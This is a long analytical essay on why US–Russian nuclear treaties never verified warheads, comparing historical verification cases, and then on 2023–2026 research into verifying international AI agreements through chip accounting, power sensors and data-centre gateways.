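In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine, according to *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. As conditions for returning, Russia demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that future talks involve Britain and France. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits, but it stopped sharing data, sending notifications and providing information from missile tests. The United States responded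 in kind.

American intelligence agencies then had to judge Russian compliance from outside. The State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, but wrote in its report on 2024 that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists says this judgement rested on national technical means. Regular data exchanges would have given analysts a declared total to compare with their own estimate. Inspections might not have settled the question, since ten visits a year would probably have missed a few extra warheads on one or two missiles.

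In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump said the offer "sounds like a good idea to me", but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an agreement. That day he called it "badly negotiated" and said Russia was grossly violating it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US urges three-way Russia, China nuclear deal, after treaty ends*. Asked whether the two countries had agreed to keep the limits during new negotiations, his spokeswoman said, "Not to my knowledge." A week later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

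Russia's offers in 2020 and 2025 both involved limits that the United States would have had to check largely by its own means. This was less of a problem in 2025, because the United States could still use satellites to count silos, submarines and bombers, which gave it some idea of how many warheads Russia could deploy. It could not have used satellites to count the stored warheads that the 2020 freeze would have covered.

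The end of New START made stored warheads more important, because either country could now legally put any number of them back on missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many each could add.

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 | 200–300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

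The United States could load its bombers within days or weeks. Loading the submarines would take many months, because each would have to return to port. The Federation of American Scientists considers the maximum increase highly unlikely, partly because a fully loaded submarine missile gives commanders fewer options. Still, planners in both countries must now allow for the possibility, with less information than they had under New START.

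### China's refusal and the Shenzhen declaration

On the day New START expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had said the day before that arms control was impossible without China. By Rubio's figures, China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and would pass 1,000 by 2030.

China's foreign ministry replied that its forces were on a totally different scale from those of the United States and Russia, and that it would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. Its ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, urged Washington to accept Putin's offer and resume talks with Moscow.

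China would probably find warhead verification harder to accept than the United States or Russia would. With only 600 warheads, it has more reason to fear that an enemy could destroy most of them in a surprise attack, and inspectors or detailed declarations could help the enemy find them. Even a hidden reserve of 100 warheads would matter to the other side, because it would be a sixth of China's arsenal.

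China has also linked arms control to other disputes. It last held arms control talks with American officials in November 2023, then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. For years it had said it would not take part until the United States and Russia made deep cuts. On 19 November 2026, Trump told Fox News that when he asked Chinese officials to stop building nuclear weapons, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his own.

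Later that day he met Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen. The Arms Control Association notes that in his published remarks, Xi did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make cuts first. This could signal flexibility, but China announced no change of policy.

In a joint declaration, the three presidents stated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" (Global Times, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). They gave no timetable and announced no talks on arms reductions. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

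In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, called the promise useful but "woefully insufficient." He pointed out that the three countries, together with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. The five countries' joint statement of January 2022 went further than the promise by including the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. In December 2026, Kimball wrote that the United States still had no nuclear arms negotiations with Russia or China in any format.

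The new dialogue could still be worthwhile, because governments can reduce the risk of an accidental war by improving emergency communications or giving notice of missile launches. But neither measure requires counting or examining warheads, so the dialogue need not create demand for warhead verification.

American capacity to verify a new treaty has also shrunk. The Federation of American Scientists reports funding cuts at the State Department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the nonproliferation office of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories. Albertson writes that much of the practical knowledge of how to negotiate and verify treaties has vanished. The cuts would probably slow any future attempt at warhead verification, though they cannot explain why earlier treaties omitted it.

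### How much bad relations explain

Poor relations are a good explanation for the loss of inspections after 2022. Putin cited the war in Ukraine when he refused to readmit American inspectors, and the invasion ended the only dialogue that might have led to talks on warheads. Few Russian officials would have wanted to show storage sites to a country that was helping Ukraine fight Russia.

But relations were much better in the mid-1990s, when Russia stopped the official talks on warheads. In 2002, the Bush administration treated friendship with Russia as a reason to do without verification. In 2010, when relations were good again, Obama and Medvedev agreed to inspections of deployed missiles but not of stored warheads. The governments had at least three opportunities while relations were good, and they did not adopt warhead authentication or monitored dismantlement.

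Even in the latest period, the two presidents' relationship is an unreliable guide to progress on arms control. Trump invited Putin to Alaska in August 2025 and called him a friend in Shenzhen, and Washington restored high-level military contacts with Moscow in February 2026. None of this restored inspections or started negotiations on warheads. Good relations between leaders may matter less than whether their governments still regard each other as military threats, but Moscow and Washington regarded each other that way in the 1980s too.

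The INF Treaty is the best evidence that hostile governments can accept inspectors. When Reagan and Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, the United States was arming Afghan rebels who were fighting Soviet troops. Each country still agreed to let the other station inspectors outside one of its missile plants. Countries that distrust each other have more reason to want verification, and Albertson argues that this is still true. He proposes a new treaty with Russia focused on inspections and information sharing rather than numerical limits.

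The comparison with the 1980s has limits. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had helped stop the US Senate from approving an earlier treaty, SALT II. By 1987 Gorbachev was trying to improve relations with the West, and soon withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan. The war in Ukraine is also closer to Russia's main cities and military bases than the war in Afghanistan was. Most importantly, the inspectors of the 1980s and early 1990s checked missiles and did not enter warhead plants.

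Gottemoeller thinks governments could quickly regain interest in negotiating, as they did during the Cold War. She suggests that peace talks over Ukraine might lead to a ban on nuclear-armed versions of the ground-launched missiles used in the war. Inspectors would then need to confirm only that certain missiles carried no nuclear warheads.

The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory in the near future. One of its researchers and Igor Morić of Princeton have proposed "Cooperative Technical Means", in which countries would use government or commercial satellites to count each other's missile launchers and track heavy bombers. This could let them verify a limit on delivery vehicles even during a long period of hostility.

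## Verification methods that did enter agreements, and how the explanations compare

Governments have sometimes let foreigners measure some of their most secret activities, and then written the method into an agreement. These cases help test the five explanations for why treaties never adopted warhead verification. If an obstacle was also present in these cases, it was probably not enough on its own to prevent warhead verification.

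### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it for 16 years, although both said they were keeping to the limit. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration said it objected because the United States could not measure Soviet explosions accurately enough.

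American analysts estimated yields from seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union. They put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some of the error was random, and the rest came from differences in rock between test sites. The hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimated the yields of explosions elsewhere. In 1965 it gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

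Analysts could have corrected for the rock if the two countries had exchanged the yields of a few past tests. They could have reduced the random error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√Z).

Combining three methods that each have a factor-of-two uncertainty would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5, or between 100 and 225 kilotons for a 150-kiloton test. But according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US government kept quoting a factor of two, applied only about half the correction for rock that the data suggested, and then accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

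President Reagan wanted to use a method called CORRTEX instead. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and a recorder on the surface measures how quickly it shortens. Analysts can work out the yield from the speed of the shock wave. The administration expected an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. But for a test near the limit, an error of one metre in the distance between the device and the cable could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

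Moscow preferred seismic measurements. In 1987 senior specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories came to Geneva to help the diplomats, and the two governments decided to compare the methods in practice, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Each country would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site. The governments agreed in advance that methods that proved accurate would become part of the treaty's verification system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

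The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Both countries had teams and equipment at each test. Americans brought home rock cores from the Soviet site, the first Soviet geological data they had seen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

The Nevada results embarrassed the Americans. CORRTEX reportedly gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. American officials insisted that the test had complied. They may well have been right, because a measurement accurate to within a factor of 1.3 could put a 140-kiloton test anywhere from 108 to 182 kilotons. By the same reasoning, a reading slightly above 150 kilotons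 for a Soviet test was weak evidence of cheating.

The experiment also had to protect information about the weapons. A cable so close to a nuclear explosion can pick up its electromagnetic pulse, which contains information about how the device performed. The pulse arrives almost at once and the shock wave later, so the equipment can block the pulse and still record the shock wave. Timing can't separate the useful information from the secret information in a warhead's gamma-ray spectrum, because both arrive together.

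The governments also kept some results from the public. The United States refused to release the yield of the Semipalatinsk test or of five earlier Soviet tests. Thomas Cochran, who later led the American team aboard the *Slava*, testified that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had told him Moscow was willing to publish the experiment's data.

The treaty's 1990 protocol adopted both methods. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it included shock wave measurements and seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990.

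Van der Vink and Paine argue that politics, not inadequate technology, had caused most of the delay. The Reagan and Bush administrations opposed a complete ban on testing. CORRTEX could not help verify one because technicians had to know about an explosion in advance to install the cable. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues welcomed this limitation because time spent on CORRTEX would delay a wider ban. Paine had a stake in the argument because he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, but the official had served in the administration he was describing.

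If this account is right, some officials supported verification of a modest treaty partly to avoid a more ambitious one. They also gave up little by accepting the modest treaty, because the United States had tested its next generation of high-yield weapons before the limit took effect in 1976 and assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same.

### Uranium that probably came from warheads

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium over 20 years. Russian plants would dilute the uranium into reactor fuel before shipping it. The fuel began arriving in June 1995, eight months before the first American monitoring visit, and about a third of the fuel delivered by the end of 1998 came from plants that did not yet have monitoring. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), American officials had deliberately accepted this to get the uranium out of Russia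 quickly.

At first, monitors could watch plant workers turn metal chips into gas, put seals on containers and copy accounting records. At one plant, they could also request samples from the pipes up to four times a year. Russia then agreed to closer monitoring in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries. Bukharin and Luongo date this deal to 1995, when the Russian atomic energy ministry was desperately short of cash. GAO, in a more detailed account, reports that Russia accepted the measures in October 1996 and received the money that December. Arms Control Today's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Commission Expands Cooperative Measures* also links the advance to a contract amendment of November 1996. Bukharin and Luongo refer to "advances", so there may have been more than one payment, but the later date seems more reliable for the main bargain.

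The new measures let American monitors watch Russian technicians use American instruments to confirm that uranium was weapons-grade. The monitors could also visit the stores that received sealed containers of weapon components from the dismantlement plants. By March 1999, the Americans had made 50 visits to four Russian sites and had kept a permanent office at one of them for more than two years.

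Russia was slower to allow equipment to continuously measure the uranium flowing through the pipes. Installation at the first plant took two years longer than planned, partly because Russian authorities had to license and certify the equipment, and partly because officials worried about how the United States would use the data. By mid-1999 the equipment was still not in routine operation there, and Russia had not agreed to a schedule for the other two diluting plants.

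Even with all this equipment working, monitors could not have proved that the uranium came from warheads. They had no access to dismantlement and could not follow the metal through the whole process. Russia had agreed to let them watch workers cut weapon components into chips, but by 1999 the two sides were still negotiating how to do this without revealing the components' shapes. American officials had suggested covering the components. A US government agency estimated that Russia had about 1,270 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at the end of 1994. Not all of it had been in weapons, so Russia could have supplied some of the 500 tonnes from other stocks.

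No one could reliably convert the amount of uranium into a number of warheads either. The Energy Department equated the first 51 tonnes with 2,040 warheads, which implies 25 kilograms in each. If each warhead contained 20 kilograms, as Bukharin and Luongo assumed, the same uranium would represent 2,550 warheads.

The deal still benefited both sides despite this uncertainty. Russia could not easily put the diluted uranium back into a bomb, whatever its origin, and Russian plants received money and work. When the US energy secretary asked in 1998 for greater access to dismantlement itself, Russian officials said this would have to be part of an arms control agreement.

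### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, went much further than any nuclear treaty between armed states. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under international inspection. Inspectors check the declared stockpiles, seal or tag items, and monitor the destruction plants while they operate. They can also take samples to confirm what the weapons contain. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Both missed the original deadline by years. By 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

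Inspectors could authenticate chemical weapons much more easily than nuclear warheads. A chemical test can show that a shell contains sarin without revealing a valuable secret, because the formula is public. The treaty's members were also giving up the whole category of weapon, so their destruction plants did not also have to repair an active arsenal, as Pantex does for American nuclear weapons.

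But the convention did not solve the problem of undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. International investigators later held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

### A score for 31 agreements

Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, used a wider comparison to ask whether more dangerous weapons receive stronger verification. They scored 31 arms control agreements from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines six variables:

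- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
- whether inspections are automatic or the host can delay or refuse them
- how many stages of a weapon's life the verification covers
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- provisions for national technical means

The team gave the first two variables a weight of 2.0 and the next two a weight of 1.5. It gave less weight to the last two, which it considered less directly related to checking weapons.

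| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Seabed Treaty, on nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

On average, treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher than those on low-risk weapons. But the Biological Weapons Convention scored very low despite the danger of the weapons it bans. Miars and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain such exceptions better than danger does. They attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that each party had a similar ability and incentive to demand strict inspections of the other.

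The team did not measure symmetry, however, and its own examples raise doubts about symmetry as an explanation. The agreement with Iran has the fourth-highest score, although inspectors checked only Iran's nuclear programme, not the other parties'. The United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty with no verification, then agreed to verification in New START eight years later. Symmetry may make strict verification easier to accept, but it does not guarantee that governments will want it.

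The scores are also less precise than two decimal places suggest. The team produced them for a two-day research event, and someone who chose different weights could get a different ranking. The sample is small, and the three highest-scoring treaties are closely related agreements between Washington and Moscow. Above all, the score measures how intensively inspectors check what a treaty covers, so START I can rank first even though its inspectors never confirmed that an object was a warhead.

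### The explanations side by side

The table compares the five explanations across the failed attempts to verify warheads. "Present" means the obstacle existed for the measure named at the top of the column, and "absent" means it did not. "Disputed" means the evidence conflicts or specialists disagree. "Untested" means the attempt ended before negotiators had to solve the problem.

| Explanation | 1994–95: data exchange and inspection of warhead components | 1997–2001: monitored destruction of strategic warheads | 2002: checks on the limit for deployed warheads | 2010: a count of stored and non-strategic warheads | 2020: a verified freeze on all warheads |
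|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immature technology | Present | Disputed | Absent | Disputed | Disputed |
| Weak political demand | Present | Disputed | Present | Present | Disputed |
| Classification law | Present | Present, untested | Absent | Disputed, untested | Disputed, untested |
| Distrust of equipment | Present, untested | Present, untested | Absent | Present, untested | Present, untested |
| Bad US–Russian relations | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Present |

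Weak demand is the only explanation that is at least arguable for every attempt. It is disputed for 1997–2001 because the presidents endorsed warhead measures but neither government would offer its own reserve. In 2020 the United States asked for a verified freeze, but did so late, leaving little time to negotiate. The legal explanation is disputed for the last two attempts because a simple count need not reveal how a warhead works. However, Bukharin and Luongo note that the United States classified the dates and times of warhead movements, which inspectors might have needed.

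The weak-demand explanation risks circular reasoning, because it can explain every failure if each one counts as proof that governments did not care enough. The marks in that row therefore need evidence from before the outcome, such as the narrow instructions that Obama and Medvedev gave their negotiators in 2009. The evidence is strongest for 2002, when the Bush administration openly said that it had not sought new verification measures.

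### Which obstacles governments overcame

The United States and the Soviet Union arranged the Joint Verification Experiment despite bad relations, while the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty they were trying to verify. Relations were improving by 1988, but the accusation gave both sides a reason to want better measurements.

Governments also found ways to use equipment the other side supplied. In the uranium purchase, Russia spent two years certifying the continuous monitors before letting the Americans install the first set, which shows that a host can certify foreign equipment for a sensitive plant when it has enough reason to. But the Americans could read the results and compare them with samples and records, and in 1988 each side could compare the cable readings with its own seismic estimates. An inspector who sees only a green light from an information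 barrier has no such check, so these cases do not show that governments can solve the hardest part of equipment authentication.

Verification technology developed quickly when there was a specific treaty to use it in. By August 1986, American scientists had tried this form of CORRTEX in four experiments in Nevada. They used it on Soviet territory in 1988, and by 1990 it was part of a treaty in force. The neutron measurement under the INF Treaty also met a need specific to that treaty. Confirming that a warhead is genuine is harder than either task, but research on it was also rarely done for a particular treaty.

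The verification methods that entered agreements offer less evidence about classification law than about the other obstacles, because they mostly avoided classified information. GAO reports that the uranium monitors saw some sensitive commercial information in plant records, but nothing classified for national security. The monitors had no access to weapon components while these still had their secret shapes. Chemical weapons inspectors did not need access to a comparable secret.

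### Obstacles that negotiators never reached

When talks end early, there is no way to know whether a later obstacle would have stopped them. Distrust of equipment, for example, did not keep stored warheads out of New START, but it might have prevented a more ambitious treaty.

The successes are similarly biased, because governments chose tasks that they expected to be able to verify without revealing too much. Their record on test yields and diluted uranium is therefore probably better than it would have been on warheads.

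Officials may also have asked for less because they thought the technical problem couldn't be solved. According to Bukharin and Luongo, Reagan administration officials said during the Senate debate on the INF Treaty that nobody could verify the elimination of warheads without unacceptable sharing of design information. If they believed this, immature technology had weakened political demand for verification before any negotiator raised the subject. They may also have been defending a treaty that excluded warheads for other reasons.

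The best evidence for separating these causes would be a case in which both governments wanted to authenticate warheads and kept negotiating until they had to approve the equipment. The Trilateral Initiative with the IAEA came closest, but its parties had chosen not to check whether the classified objects were warheads.

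## 2023–2026: research on verifying AI agreements, and who has asked for it

Since 2023, researchers have been designing methods of AI verification, which would let one party to an international agreement on AI check another's claims about chips, training or models. The governments that lead in AI have not yet agreed on any limits to check. Many of the researchers draw on nuclear arms control and want to have methods ready before governments ask for them. American and Russian weapons laboratories hoped to do the same for warheads in the 1990s.

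### What an agreement might require

Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, usually thousands of them in a data centre. An agreement could cap the number of calculations in one training run, require governments to declare their large data centres, or require developers to test models before releasing them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to measure how far a new model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the model widely.

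Most proposals concentrate on the chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford published in 2025, argue that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects. Under the approach in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), whose title refers to the most common kind of AI chip, inspectors would have to account for all computing above a threshold, the amount at which a violation becomes possible. The number of calculations in a training run is

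C = N × r × u × t,

where N is the number of chips, r the most calculations each can do in a second, u the share of that maximum they achieve, and t the time in seconds. Suppose 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and run at 40 per cent of that for 90 days. They perform about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. A hidden group of 1,000 chips would need 900 days to do the same.

But if better algorithms cut the calculations needed for an equally capable model to a tenth, the hidden group could train one in 90 days. Undeclared chips would matter more as algorithms improved, much as hidden warheads matter more when arsenals shrink. Harack and colleagues assume algorithms may improve quickly. They also assume developers will be able to split training among several data centres with little loss, so inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

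Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' work into four questions. Did the declared computation produce the model its owner says it produced? Does the model have the properties the rules require? Has the owner accounted for everything its known data centres did? Does it have any hidden data centres? Nuclear inspectors also face the problem of hidden sites. The first two questions resemble warhead authentication, because answering them requires examining something the owner wants to keep secret.

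### Chips, sensors and a shared data centre

Chip accounting would work much like nuclear material accounting. Owners would declare their advanced chips, and inspectors would check the declarations and look for missing or undeclared chips. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker, who was also lead author of the 2025 study, estimates very roughly that these inspections would cost no more than the nuclear material inspections states already accept. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only the technical feasibility of chip tracking and inspections. It leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes, which are the kind that stopped the measurements at Mayak.

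Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are doing. One approach is to have the operator declare its work in detail, then recompute a random sample of it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes this as future work, including about four person-years on tools to translate chip programs into a standard description. The plan leaves open what happens if an attacker alters a computation while it runs so that it appears to comply.

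Another approach is to monitor the chips from outside, and researchers have tested this as well as designed it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded the current while the chip did work that a hypothetical agreement allowed, such as answering requests with a small language model. He fitted a detector to those recordings alone. It flagged nearly all the forbidden training he ran, including training disguised in several ways, and raised few false alarms.

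This result is promising, but the test was easy because Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and nobody tuned a disguise to defeat the detector. He also found a weakness familiar from template measurements. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making the reference recordings, the detector can learn to accept training, with no sign that anything is wrong. The verifier can run a known training job to check whether the detector flags it, but this exposes only some bad references.

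Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. All traffic passes through the gateway, which removes variations in timing and addressing that could carry a hidden message.
2. The gateway hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the contents.
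3. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility reruns the computation to see whether it gives the recorded output, without showing the data to the verifier.

The sealed warhead records that Perry tested rely on the same idea, and the sampling arithmetic works as it does for warhead tags. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The gateway would make it hard to send the results of a secret computation out through the cables, but it would not prevent the computation itself. Inspectors would still have to watch the building for other ways of getting the results out.

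The secure facility in the last step does not exist yet either. Harack and colleagues call it a mutually verified data centre. Both parties would inspect its chips and software. It would then serve as an information barrier, running tests on private models and reporting only the answers.

| Method | What it would check | State of development | Closest warhead method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Number and location of chips | Proposed procedures, based on nuclear inspections | Tags and declarations |
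| Security features inside chips | What each chip computed | Some in commercial use, but not for verifying agreements | Information barrier |
| Current sensor | Whether a chip does only declared work | Laboratory test on one chip | Template measurement |
| Network gateway | Whether results of undeclared work leave the site | Design | Encrypted warhead records |
| Mutually verified data centre | Whether declared work is genuine and permitted | Proposal | Information barrier |

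Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until those methods improve substantially. Researchers have yet to build or stress-test many of them. For now, governments would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and their own intelligence agencies, and it is unclear how effective these sources would be.

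Estimates of how long the remaining work would take deserve some caution. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration gateway in a few months, and they may be right, but the device would also have to withstand attempts to cheat it. In 1998, the leaders of the American and Russian warhead programme thought their technology could be ready within a year of a political decision, yet its hardest problem remained unsolved long afterwards.

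### Baker's lessons and the warhead record

Baker studied the safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons, the treaties limiting American and Russian missiles, and the bans on nuclear tests. He concluded that the foreseeable difficulties of verifying large-scale AI training would be no worse than ones states had already managed, provided that they prepared. They would need to start early on developing methods that protect secrets, resist tampering and cost an acceptable amount, and to set up an incomplete verification system with legal powers that officials could extend when the political will arose.

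His best evidence for starting with an incomplete system comes from the IAEA. It at first inspected only research reactors, then expanded during the 1960s to all of a state's declared nuclear facilities. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting. The agency then began using powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples. Wider powers to look for secret sites needed approval from national legislatures, which took years longer.

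The warhead record only partly supports doing verification research early. Field Test 34 shows why it helps to have a method ready, since in 1967 American diplomats had no acceptable one to propose. But early research gave governments an option they did not want to use. By 2002 inspectors had been counting reentry vehicles for years, and the Bush administration still chose a warhead limit without verification. Early research may also be hard to complete before there is an agreement. Luke found that designers of information barriers needed to know what inspectors would measure under a particular agreement, and AI researchers have no agreement to design for.

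Baker's case for a system that can grow is stronger. Officers who had shown covered reentry vehicles to inspectors under START I later let them count the actual number under New START. Inspections did not extend to stored warheads, because that would have required a new treaty. Powers to expand inspections without one might have helped, although it is doubtful that either government would have signed a treaty that could later let inspectors into its bunkers. The system could also shrink, as it did when inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed.

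Baker reaches his optimistic conclusion by calling a difficulty manageable if at least one successful nuclear system faced something similar. But states disclosed sensitive sites under one agreement and accepted costly inspections under another, while an AI agreement might have to overcome all these difficulties at once. Baker also relies on systems that states adopted, which leaves out the failures. The strictest of these systems, the IAEA's, mostly binds states without nuclear weapons, while the leading AI powers would have to accept inspections themselves.

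His comparison works best for counting chips, which resembles counting covered reentry vehicles. It is less reassuring about checks on training runs and models, where a machine must examine the secret itself, something no nuclear agreement has required for warheads.

### Four of the obstacles, applied to AI

The technology for verifying AI agreements is immature, as warhead verification technology was, but researchers can test it more easily. Few people could measure a real warhead, and the exercises in Norway and at Jülich had to use substitutes. AI chips are commercial products, and Kimpson has published his recordings, so outsiders can try to defeat his detector without permission from a weapons laboratory.

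Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, while AI may advance considerably during a single negotiation. They also argue that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that experts could check against objective standards, and that nobody has a comparable way to detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. The second argument applies less to counting chips or calculations, but an inspector could confirm that a training run stayed under its limit and still not know whether the model was dangerous. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult to choose technical rules that achieve their purpose.

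Secrecy law is less of a barrier to verifying most AI work than to verifying warheads. American officials need an Agreement for Cooperation before they can share Restricted Data with Russia, but a company can show its trade secrets to an outsider under a contract. This advantage would disappear at data centres used by armies and intelligence agencies. Harack and colleagues assume that such agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that a treaty might have to cover them. An agreement could exempt those sites, as the American plan of the 1990s exempted fissile material still inside weapons, but that would leave an obvious place to cheat.

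Companies may be more protective of their model weights than the law requires. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that make a model work. Someone who copies them has the model and needs only chips to run it, whereas someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium and a factory. In Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an advocate of AI regulation says it seems "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. Even the suspicion of theft would make these companies wary of any Chinese device in their data centres.

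Export controls are more like Restricted Data, because companies cannot waive them. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips but has allowed some sales under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) A shared data centre containing such chips could therefore need American approval, depending on where it was built and who could use it. The controls have also made chip accounting harder by giving people a reason to conceal sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, helped supply restricted chips to China. If advanced chips have reached China secretly, inspectors would start with an uncertain count of the chips there.

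AI verification most resembles warhead verification in the difficulty of trusting the equipment. Security features built into chips would give inspectors the clearest view, but both parties would have to trust the manufacturer. Nvidia, the world's leading AI chipmaker, is American, so Chinese officials would have to believe that its chips reported accurately on American training and did not leak secrets from Chinese data centres. The Princeton researchers could examine a 1970s processor under a microscope, but a modern AI chip is much harder to inspect this way because it has billions of transistors. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check chips, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

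Their gateway is meant to avoid this problem. Each party relies on some of the processors, but the two never have to trust the same one. Optical splitters let the operator see everything that reaches the verifier, so the operator can confirm that the gateway sends only hashes. The two parties together generate any random numbers the gateway needs, so neither can choose them.

A verifier who doubts the result of a computation can also have another machine repeat it, a check that isn't available to an inspector who doubts the green light on a warhead test. But large AI computations do not always give exactly the same result twice, so an operator has some room to hide information in the differences.

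Data can also be sent abroad, whereas a warhead stays on its owner's territory. A mutually verified data centre could be built in a neutral country, where both parties could watch its construction and guard it afterwards. They would still have to trust the chips inside, and a developer would have to send its encrypted model abroad. But neither party would need to be the last to have private access to the machine.

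In mid-November 2026, days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States moved to tighten its restrictions on chips for China, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China threatened countermeasures. At the meeting Trump called Xi a friend, and China's account of it included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Rivalry need not prevent inspections, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to them in the INF Treaty, but friendly words may not be enough to produce them, as the summits of 2002 showed.

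### Who has asked for AI verification

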